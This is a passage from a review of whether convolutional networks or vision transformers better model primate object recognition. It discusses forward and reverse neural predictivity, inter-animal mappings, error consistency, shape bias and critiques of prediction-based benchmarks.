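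The evidence for a plateau is therefore stronger than the evidence for a decline. Across several datasets and measures, raising accuracy above about 70% no longer reliably improves the match to IT, but the size of any decline depends on the neurons, the layer and how the scores are summarised. If there is even a modest decline, a fair comparison of CNNs and ViTs has to match the models on accuracy as well as training.

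## Predicting model units from neurons

Linsley, Feng and Serre found that no design choice, including convolution or attention, affected how well the most accurate networks predicted IT responses. Forward predictivity may miss differences between networks, because the regression can predict each neuron using only the parts of a network that fit it. Several recent studies use stricter tests, the most direct of which reverses the regression and predicts the network's units from the neurons.

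### What a linear regression can hide

A regression gets its weights from the neural data, so it can recombine a network's features as well as select them. Suppose network A has one unit that measures how curved a shape is, c, and another that measures its size, s. Network B has two units that respond to c + s and c − s. For a neuron that responds only to curvature, the regression on network A uses weights of 1 and 0. The regression on network B uses ½ and ½, because

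½(c + s) + ½(c − s) = c

Both predictions are perfect, although no unit in network B behaves like the neuron. The same holds for whole layers. If one layer's features are X and another's are XM, where M is any invertible matrix, then

Xw = (XM)(M⁻¹w)

so any prediction that one layer can make, the other can make too. Ridge regression weakens this equivalence somewhat, because the two sets of weights may differ in size and therefore in cost.

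### Predicting visual responses from captions

The features can even come from text rather than the image. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used 16 language models to predict brain responses to 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They gave each model five captions per photograph, averaged its internal representations of the captions, and fitted a regression from these averages to the brain data. They fitted the same kind of regression for 13 vision networks trained without labels or text and 10 networks trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, all of which received the photographs themselves.

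The brain data were fMRI from four people and recordings from six macaques, five with electrodes in IT and one with electrodes in V1.

| Region | Vision only | Vision and language | Language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human higher visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

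The language models reached 91% of the vision networks' average score in human higher visual cortex and 77% in macaque IT. They did much worse in the early areas, so the regression does not succeed with every combination of features and responses.

Conwell and colleagues favour the explanation that language models predict human responses because captions reflect the same regularities in the visual world that vision networks learn from pictures. Some researchers had taken the models' success as a sign that language shapes human vision, but macaques have no language. Conwell and colleagues also examined the part of the human responses that macaque IT could not predict, and a vision network accounted for slightly more of it than a language model did.

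The gap may be larger in macaques for reasons other than a difference between species. fMRI may include later activity, such as feedback, that the macaque recordings did not capture, and the macaques had seen few natural scenes.

A language model has no receptive fields and no map of the image, so its IT score cannot come from processing images as the ventral stream does. The people who wrote the captions had already recognised the objects, and the regression can use the names they gave them. If a neuron fires more to animals, for example, the word "dog" helps to predict its response. Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that category labels alone predicted IT better than chance, and captions contain much more information than a label. A network can therefore get much of its IT score by representing what is in a picture, whether it does so through convolution, attention or text.

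### Regressions in both directions

If a network represents images as IT does, IT responses should also predict the network's units. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested this in macaques, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026. The reverse regression has the form

a = Yv + ε

where a now holds one model unit's responses, Y holds those of the recorded sites, and v and ε are again the weights and the error. Reverse predictivity is the share of a unit's variance that this regression explains on images left out of the fit. Averaging it over units gives a score for the network.

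The main set of 1,320 images showed ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, cars and chairs, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers also used 300 images of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. A conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), describes recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques. The monkeys performed 45 tasks, one for each pair of objects, and 80 people supplied behavioural data.

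Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that IT neurons could not predict. Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts poorly "unique". They found no such asymmetry between directions when they predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's.

Common units were also more closely related to behaviour. In the conference abstract, the tenth of units with the highest explained variance were better than the lowest tenth at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. Likewise, the IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted best were better at predicting human behaviour. Since IT also contains neurons that are harder to predict from another animal, a single unique unit is weak evidence that a network is unlike the brain. The evidence is stronger if the network has many more such units than another monkey's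 IT would.

The asymmetry appeared in a ViT and in three CNNs: AlexNet, Inception-v3 and a version of ResNet-50. So neither convolution nor attention is enough to prevent it. The size of the asymmetry may still differ between CNNs and ViTs, but a difference would be hard to attribute to architecture because feature dimensionality, training objectives and adversarial robustness also affect reverse predictivity.

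The talk abstract *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* reports that increasing a network's capacity or optimising its performance on a single task tended to raise forward predictivity but lower reverse predictivity. Training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives could improve both. Comparing a large ViT with a small CNN would therefore confuse architecture with capacity for reverse predictivity too.

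#### Combining the two scores

Muzellec and Kar also introduced a score that combines forward predictivity, F, with reverse predictivity, R:

2FR/(F + R)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values. If F is 50% and R is 12.5%, the result is

2 × 0.5 × 0.125 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2

or 20%, whereas the ordinary average would be about 31%. Even perfect forward predictivity would raise the combined score only to 22%, but raising reverse predictivity to 50% would raise it to 50%. The combined score therefore gives researchers much more to gain from improving the weaker direction.

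### The number of recorded neurons

Low reverse predictivity could also result from recording too few neurons. Researchers can read the activity of every unit in a network, but they recorded from only a few hundred sites in IT, which contains millions of neurons. A unit that seems to have no counterpart in IT might closely resemble a neuron that wasn't recorded.

A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that IT responses vary along 500 independent dimensions of equal strength, and that each neuron responds to a random mixture of them. Suppose also that a network has 2,000 units that are random mixtures of the same 500 dimensions. With enough images and no noise, the network can predict every neuron perfectly. But 100 recorded neurons can cover only 100 of the 500 dimensions, so on average they explain 20% of a unit's variance. Forward predictivity is therefore 100% and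 reverse predictivity is 20%, even though the network and IT contain the same information.

The symmetry between monkeys would not by itself establish that the asymmetry with networks reflects a real mismatch, although Muzellec and Kar take it as confirmation. In the example, two monkeys with 100 recorded neurons each would predict each other equally well, at 20%, just because the samples are the same size.

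How well one monkey's neurons predict another's is more informative. In the example, the recorded neurons predict the network's units and another monkey's neurons equally well. If real IT sites predict another monkey's neurons clearly better than they predict a network's units, a shortage of sites cannot be the whole explanation, because it would limit both predictions. Kar told York University that the brain cannot predict many of a model's features as well as the model predicts the brain, and that this problem does not arise between two brains, which suggests such a difference.

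Another safeguard would be to use equal numbers of model units and neurons. Cadieu and colleagues did this in 2014, comparing 80 network features with 80 recording sites. In the example, 100 units drawn at random from the network would explain only 20% of a neuron's variance, and the asymmetry would disappear.

The link with behaviour gives some further support for a real mismatch. If the electrodes had missed the unique units' counterparts by chance, the unique units should predict behaviour about as well as the common units do, but they predict it less well. However, the missed neurons may not be a random sample. Electrode arrays cover only some parts of IT, and researchers often exclude unreliable sites, so neurons with unusual preferences could be missing from both monkeys' recordings. The monkey control supports a real mismatch, but it doesn't show how much of the asymmetry would remain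 with far more complete recordings.

### Changing the spectrum of a ResNet

In August 2026, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski reported in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that a change in training could greatly raise reverse predictivity. They trained ResNet-50s without labels, using SimCLR on 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's thousand categories. They then tested the networks on Majaj and Hong's IT recordings, keeping only sites with a split-half reliability above 0.7. They did not use the neural data to train the networks.

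The researchers changed how the variance in one late layer was distributed. The variances along the layer's principal components, listed from largest to smallest, form its spectrum. In many networks, and in visual cortex, it roughly follows a power law,

λ_i ∝ i^(−α)

where λ_i is the share of variance along component i. A higher α means that the variance falls off faster. For example, the fifteenth component has 58% as much variance as the fifth when α is 0.5, 33% when it is 1 and 19% when it is 1.5.

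During training, the researchers estimated α from components 5 to 15 and added a penalty that grew with its distance from a target value:

L = L_contrastive + λ|α − α_target|

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The architecture and the rest of the training procedure stayed the same.

With a strong penalty, average reverse predictivity rose from 12% in the ordinary network to 29% in the networks with the highest α, between 1.2 and 1.6. The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. Forward predictivity fell, and it depended more on the strength of the penalty than on α. The penalty alone did not produce the gain in reverse predictivity, because penalized networks with about the same α as the ordinary network had lower reverse predictivity.

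Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss of forward predictivity as modest, but their other figures suggest a substantial one. Rearranging the formula for the combined score, B, gives

F = BR/(2R − B)

A combined score of 31% and reverse predictivity of 29% give a forward predictivity (F) of about 33%. For the ordinary network, the rounded figures of 20% and 12% give 60%, although a reverse score of 12.5% would give 50%. This rough estimate implies that forward predictivity fell by about 10 percentage points or more.

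Among the common units, the fifth that IT predicted best, forward and reverse predictivity became nearly equal at intermediate values of α. At the highest values, reverse predictivity reached 45% while forward predictivity fell to 37%. The fifth that IT predicted worst improved much less.

A higher reverse score does not necessarily mean that a network has become more like IT. The layer's effective dimensionality, defined as

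(Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

fell as α rose. This quantity is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten components, and approaches 1 as a single component comes to dominate. With fewer effective dimensions, the units have more in common, and a small number of recording sites can predict more of their activity. In an extreme case, a network whose units all copied one IT neuron would have perfect reverse predictivity and would be a very poor model of IT.

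The values of α support this concern. The initial target was about 1, because earlier work had found that value in visual cortex, but reverse predictivity was highest in networks with a steeper spectrum. If the improvement came from matching the brain's spectrum, it should have peaked near 1. The experiment shows that two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in reverse predictivity, but it does not compare convolution with attention, since every network was a ResNet-50.

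### Mappings that relate one animal to another

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a successful model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Applying this standard requires a rule for which differences to ignore. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so if every neuron needed an exact counterpart, one monkey would fail as a model of another.

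Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, look for the most restrictive set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same set of mappings to compare a network with an animal. Since the responses of any animal in a population should predict those of any other, they test the network in both directions, predicting neurons from model units and model units from neurons.

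A suitable mapping has to find the same area similar across animals while keeping different areas apart. Thobani and colleagues measure this with

s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between an area and the same area in other animals, and b is its average dissimilarity to other areas. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.5. A very strict mapping might make everything look dissimilar, with a at 0.8 and b at 0.9, and the score would fall to 0.11. Excessive strictness can therefore make areas harder to identify.

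The researchers first tried this on copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting points. A linear map related the copies' responses closely before each layer's nonlinearity, but less well after it. So they designed a mapping that undoes the nonlinearity, applies a linear map and restores the nonlinearity. It predicted one copy's responses from another's better than ordinary regression did, and it distinguished the layers better.

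An approximate version of this mapping also improved predictions between mice in recordings from six visual areas in 31 animals. In human fMRI, it did no better than ridge regression, possibly because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, which obscures the nonlinearity. In both mice and people, a method that matches individual units predicted responses less accurately than ridge regression and was worse at separating visual areas.

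Ordinary linear regression may therefore be a reasonable way to compare models with human scans, if researchers use it in both directions. Thobani and colleagues tested this on topographic networks, which place their units on a simulated sheet of cortex and learn to make neighbouring units respond alike. Predicting the brain from the networks hardly distinguished topographic networks from those without the spatial constraint, but predicting the networks from the brain separated them strongly and favoured topographic networks with an intermediate constraint.

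This result supports spatial organisation but is not evidence for either convolution or attention. It may also share a weakness with the spectrum experiment. A constraint that makes neighbouring units respond alike can make them more redundant, which would raise reverse predictivity by itself. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that recording only a sample of neurons may affect predictions from brain to model, and plan to study this further.

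They also compared two CNNs, AlexNet and a ResNet, with a standard ViT and a hybrid that puts a ViT on top of a ResNet. Regression in both directions distinguished the four networks more than matching individual units did. Earlier work had found that regression from model to brain did not distinguish them. The researchers present their finding as a result about the method, not as evidence for either architecture. Four networks, one of them a hybrid, would be too few to support such a conclusion.

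### Profiles across brain regions

The cross-region test in *Only Brains Align with Brains* also uses other brains as its standard, but it compares the pattern of a network's scores across many regions. A good model of V1 should predict V1 well and higher areas less well, because features become more complex along the ventral stream. Under regression, V-JEPA 2 predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well, so it may be useful for predicting V1 responses without resembling V1.

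The brain profiles are consistent across people and partly reflect anatomy. In six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they were more similar than chance to estimates of the connections between regions, which came from scans of 1,065 other people. This makes it less likely that the profiles in early visual cortex are a peculiarity of the fMRI data. In V4 and the higher ventral regions, which matter most for object recognition, the similarity did not exceed chance.

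The researchers repeatedly resampled the ten participants to calculate a 95% interval for the best network's average score. They counted any network whose average fell inside this interval as equivalent to the best. Several networks qualified in most regions, but requiring their profiles to be equivalent as well greatly reduced the number of candidates.

Training images and task must matter a great deal to the ordinary scores, because networks with nearly the same architecture appeared at both ends of the ranking. Of the 47 networks, 26 were based on ResNet-50 and trained on the same indoor scenes for different tasks, and they consistently scored below all the others. CLIP's ResNet-50 version was among the best, as was its ViT version.

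### Shared dimensions and the responses they predict

Two studies from May 2026 examine which dimensions of a network or a brain contribute to an overall score. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) uses repeated fMRI measurements to find the reproducible dimensions of a person's responses, then tests which of them can be predicted from other people's brains and which from a network. Two networks could explain the same total variance while recovering different dimensions. The study finds that prediction accuracy alone can hide such mismatches between networks and brains.

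*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reduces each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions, with every image given a non-negative value on each. It then uses these dimensions to predict the IT responses in the TVSD. The analysis covers only the reliable sites, 157 in one macaque and 141 in the other.

Giving every model 50 dimensions makes comparisons between architectures fairer, because a large ViT no longer gives the regression more features than a small CNN. The study also repeats the regression with only the 25 dimensions most widely shared across models, and again with only the 25 most specific to each model.

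This split could help test whether CNNs and ViTs score alike because of the dimensions they share, a possibility raised by Chen and Bonner's results. An advantage for convolution or attention would be more likely to appear in the half that other models do not share.

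## Recognition errors, shape and texture as tests of the two architectures

Most of the evidence on CNNs and ViTs so far comes from neural recordings, but a model of object recognition should also behave like a primate. Mistakes are a better test of this than correct answers, because people and good networks name almost everything correctly in easy photographs, whatever features they rely on. With harder images, a person who relies on an animal's outline will fail on different ones than a network that relies on its fur.

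Shared mistakes are a minimum requirement for a model of recognition, because two observers whose mistakes are unrelated are not using the same strategy. But shared mistakes don't prove similar processing. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps.

### Agreement beyond accuracy

The simplest way to compare two observers is to count the images that both get right or both get wrong. Accurate observers score well even if they have nothing else in common. If a person and a network each name 95 of 100 images correctly and fail on entirely different ones, they still agree on 90.

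Error consistency corrects for this. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, observers whose errors were independent would agree on a share of images equal to

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that the observers agree as often as chance predicts. In the example, c_exp is 0.905 and c_obs is 0.90, so κ is about −0.05. If each observer instead names 80 of 100 images correctly, and 12 of the 20 images each gets wrong are the same, then both are right on 72. They agree on 84 images in total, compared with the 68 expected by chance, so κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

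κ can reach 1 only if the two observers are equally accurate. On silhouettes of objects, people in the 2020 study averaged 75% correct and CNNs 54%. Observers with those accuracies can agree on at most 79% of the images, and chance gives 52%, so κ cannot exceed about 0.56. A network that becomes more accurate on unusual images therefore has more room to score well.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet and with the recurrent CORnet-S. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, people agreed with one another at κ = 0.331. ResNet-50 agreed with people at only 0.068, CORnet-S at 0.066 and AlexNet at 0.080, while CORnet-S and ResNet-50 agreed with each other at 0.711. CORnet-S did not make human-like mistakes, even though it is recurrent and had led the overall Brain-Score comparison in 2019.

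The CNNs also agreed with one another more than people did. This could be because they all used convolution or because they were all trained on ImageNet.

### Images with conflicting shape and texture

The mixed images come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used an image-processing method called style transfer to give one object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these from separate images of objects and textures that four CNNs had all recognised correctly. People and networks then assigned each mixed image to one of 16 categories. The researchers told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

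Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network labels 100 images of cats with elephant skin and answers "cat" for 20, "elephant" for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
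| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The texture bias of CNNs could come from convolution, which builds features from small neighbourhoods, or from ImageNet, if texture is enough to classify its photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested the second explanation with a modified ResNet-50 in which each unit received input from at most a 9-by-9-pixel square of the image. Squares this small contain little information about an object's shape, but the correct label was still among the network's top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

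The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless as clues. The modified network scored only 10% on this set. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it scored 79%, and its shape bias on the mixed images rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture had not changed, so a CNN can learn to rely on shape if shape is the more useful clue in its training images.

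### The first comparison with vision transformers

A ViT's first block can already combine distant parts of an image, which might make a ViT more sensitive to overall shape than a convolutional network. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* by comparing four ViTs with one ResNet-50 on the mixed images. All five networks had learned from the same two versions of ImageNet, so the training images cannot explain the differences between them.

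The ViTs had a higher shape bias than the ResNet, and their errors were more consistent with people's, as measured by κ. But κ doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person mistakes a car for a truck and a network mistakes it for a dog, the two responses still count as agreement.

Tuli and colleagues therefore also compared the kinds of mistake. With 16 categories there are 16 × 15 = 240 ways to mistake one for another. The researchers calculated the share of a network's errors that fell into each, and did the same for people. They compared the two sets of shares, p and q, with the Jensen–Shannon distance,

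JS(p, q) = √[(D(p‖m) + D(q‖m))/2]

where m is the average of p and q, and D(p‖m) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i/m_i). The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. It does not depend on the total number of errors.

The result depended on how finely the researchers divided the errors. The ViTs were closer to people when the researchers counted only which categories a network got wrong, but the ResNet was closer when they also counted what the network mistook each category for. Shape bias could not have revealed this, because it leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. The finer measure is probably noisier, since 1,280 images allow an average of at most about five errors for each kind of confusion.

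The researchers then trained the ResNet and the smallest ViT further on photographs they had rotated, blurred, recoloured or partly covered. Shape bias rose in both networks, but the ResNet's errors became less consistent with people's, and the consistency of the ViT's errors with people's did not change significantly. A network can therefore come to rely more on shape without its errors becoming more like people's.

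This early result comes from a single CNN, a ResNet, so it may not apply to other convolutional networks. The ViTs also varied in size, and Tuli and colleagues left the effect of size to later work.

### Fifty-two networks and much larger training sets

A month later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a far broader comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 networks, five of them ViTs, on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Ninety people classified the same images in the laboratory, giving 85,120 answers in total.

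Architecture affected the results, but the number of training images mattered more. ViTs trained on about a million images recognised the altered pictures more accurately than standard CNNs did, and had a higher shape bias than most of them. However, conventional CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images were more accurate than a small ViT trained on one million.

Most networks made similar mistakes on sketches, whether they were CNNs or ViTs and whether or not they had learned from labels. The exceptions were a few networks with very large training sets, including CLIP, which used a ViT trained on 400 million images, and a conventional CNN trained on 940 million. Some of these agreed with people more than with the standard networks.

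Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on texture, because those pictures make the shortcuts possible. If so, the choice of images should affect errors more than the choice of architecture. They confirmed this for two CNNs. A ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs agreed with each other more than two networks with the same architecture did when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on the repainted version.

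The benefit of more data was uneven. On five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate networks also made mistakes more like people's. On the other 12, a large gap remained between the mistakes of networks and people, and greater accuracy did not reduce it. *LAION-C* (2025), a later benchmark with new kinds of distortion, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for agreement between networks and people.

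Stronger adversarial training produced a stronger shape bias, but rotating an image by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%, so a high shape bias does not make a network's recognition humanlike in general. Architecture may also matter more for some kinds of training than for others. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did very poorly on the altered images, although CLIP with a ViT did well.

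### Squares, kites and irregular quadrilaterals

In July 2026, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues compared CNNs and ViTs on simpler images in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* Their first test used data from 330 people who had looked for the odd one out among nine quadrilaterals. The other eight were the same shape at different sizes and angles. People find a square among irregular shapes faster and more accurately than they find one irregular shape among copies of another. Dividing accuracy by response time gives a measure of how different two shapes look.

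The researchers used RSA to compare these differences with those inside each network. The best networks had a correlation with people of close to 0.9, where the noise ceiling was 0.99. A hand-built model that lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides reached 0.68. Every network trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, scored higher than the hand-built model, while networks trained only on ImageNet's standard set of a million images all scored lower.

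To see which factors mattered, Pajot and colleagues predicted each network's score from its training set size, number of parameters, architecture and training method. They then shuffled one factor at a time among the networks and measured how much the explained variance fell. It fell by 0.84 when they shuffled training set size and by 0.23 when they shuffled architecture. ViTs had the advantage over convolutional networks in this analysis. Shuffling the number of parameters or the training method had no measurable effect.

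The advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.17) when the researchers limited the CNNs to ConvNeXt, a family redesigned to resemble transformers. The same happened in a second test, in which people memorised one of 68 more varied shapes and then found it among six.

Pajot and colleagues explain that many older CNNs gain less from huge training sets than newer networks do. The CNNs in the full sample tended to be older, so comparing them with ViTs also meant comparing older designs with newer ones. ConvNeXt makes good use of large training sets without attention. This doesn't establish that convolution and attention are equally good, because a smaller sample also makes a real difference harder to detect.

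Several confounds remain:

- Networks trained to classify images mostly had small training sets (r = −0.69), and those trained like CLIP had larger ones (r = 0.50). The effects of training method and amount of data are therefore hard to separate.
- Larger networks also tended to have larger training sets (r = 0.32).
- Larger collections contain more varied pictures, probably including diagrams and geometry problems much like the test shapes.
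- The researchers used the layer of each network that best matched people on the test itself, which can inflate scores.

In a third test, networks had to match photographs of 24 things with drawings made of a few triangles, rectangles and ellipses. The training method mattered most, and architecture explained no additional variance. The best network gave the correct drawing an average rank of 2.2, while the researchers assume that people would always rank it first.

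Geometric shapes are also an awkward test for models of the ventral stream. Pajot and colleagues cite earlier work in which CNNs matched how non-human primates perceive quadrilaterals but did not reproduce people's sensitivity to geometric regularity. A network that responds more like people on this task may therefore have a sensitivity that macaques, the usual source of neural recordings, lack.

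### The case against judging models by prediction

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) object more generally that accurate predictions on large sets of photographs reveal little about how a network recognises objects, because shape, texture, colour and background vary together in photographs. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time shown on a mechanical one, they note, though the two work entirely differently. They want researchers to change one image feature at a time, as psychologists do, and check whether networks and people respond alike.

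In one experiment, researchers trained a network on photographs to which they had added small patches of pixels that gave away the category. The network learned to use the patches instead of the object. Under RSA, it could still match macaque IT as well as a network trained on normal images, but only when the positions of the patches mirrored how differently IT responds to the categories. The experiment shows that a high RSA score can come from the wrong features, but not how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

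Bowers and colleagues then list findings from psychology that networks fail to reproduce. For example:

- CNNs recognise a silhouette less well when its outline is jagged than when its parts are rearranged. People show the opposite pattern.
- People notice when a line in a simple figure moves from above another line to below it. Networks confuse the two figures, even after training on such relations.
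- Two short lines are harder for people to compare when a square surrounds them, but easier again when more squares appear alongside. Standard networks show no such recovery.

They also doubt that different training images would fix the texture bias. In one experiment, people and networks learned new categories that differed in shape and in some other feature, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape, but a ResNet-50 that had already learned to favour shape relied on the other feature, even when the researchers retrained only its last layer. Its shape bias on the mixed images evidently did not carry over to the new task.

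### The commentaries and the reply

The journal published the article with commentaries. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and five co-authors, several of whom built Brain-Score, wrote the most direct defence of network models. They argue that a theory of vision must work on any image, and that models made for one illusion or one kind of shape cover almost none of what people can see. They also object that Bowers and colleagues reject networks as the leading models of human vision without offering a better one.

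They accept that the listed findings are worth testing and have begun to turn them into benchmarks. On the first benchmark, which concerns the arrangement of an object's parts, some networks scored within the noise ceiling of the human data. They also point out that two of the cited papers contain no human data and so cannot show a difference between networks and people. Three others report measurements, such as reaction times, that networks do not yet have a standard way to predict.

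Linsley and Serre propose a remedy in the title of another commentary, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023). This agrees with their work on the harmonizer, which improved both kinds of network by changing their training.

In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues say they do not want to abandon neural networks, but they reject the demand that every model work on photographs. Some older models accept only line drawings, yet they account for findings that modern networks do not, such as people's sensitivity to the relations between parts. The reply also quotes a commentary by Golan and colleagues, who argue that controlled experiments reflect the experimenter's assumptions and may not capture the difficulty of natural images. Bowers and colleagues answer that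 a set of photographs also reflects assumptions, which nobody has stated.

They are right that DiCarlo and his co-authors do not address the main problem, that a high score may come from the wrong features. Adding new tests to Brain-Score will not solve it if the platform averages over the conditions that made each experiment informative. According to the original article, the platform already does this with the 2021 data from Geirhos and colleagues. The reply also notes that the published study behind the new benchmark found that two standard CNNs, a CORnet model and a ViT all failed to use the arrangement of parts as people do. Both reports can be true if other networks do better or if the benchmark scores them differently.

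Besides photographs and psychology experiments, designing images to control neurons is another way to test models, and it is also controlled. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did much better on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50 with similar prediction scores. This result supports Bowers and colleagues' warning about prediction scores, and it also shows that some networks can pass a more demanding test.

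### A controlled test with the same training images

One experiment of the kind Bowers and colleagues recommend also separates the effects of architecture from those of training images. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) measures how well people and networks recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. The fragments are either short lines that follow the outline or dots that give no direction. People do better with the lines, which the study calls an integration bias.

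Among networks trained only on standard ImageNet, CNNs named 32.5% of the objects correctly and ViTs 31.2%, which is not a significant difference. The integration bias was 10.1% for CNNs and 7.8% for ViTs. This difference favours the CNNs, but with p = 0.016 it was not significant at the study's threshold of 0.01, though it would have been at the more common 0.05. If the ability to combine distant parts of an image gave ViTs a more human sense of shape, they should have shown the larger bias.

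Networks trained on the same photographs may still be trained differently, because researchers alter the photographs in different ways during training. In the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that these alterations fully explained why networks trained with SimCLR performed unusually well on images with noise or low contrast. Networks trained with labels did just as well when their training images were altered in the same way. Differences in these alterations could also explain why the ViTs had a stronger shape bias.

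The behavioural evidence therefore gives no good reason to prefer either architecture. With similar training images, ViTs did better on shape bias and altered photographs, neither architecture did clearly better on fragments, and Tuli's comparison of mistakes gave mixed results. *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports smaller average errors for CNNs in judging lengths, angles and areas in charts, though this task is further from object recognition. The most direct evidence is a study cited by Pajot and colleagues. It controlled for both the training images and the training objective, and found that ViTs were not consistently more human-like.
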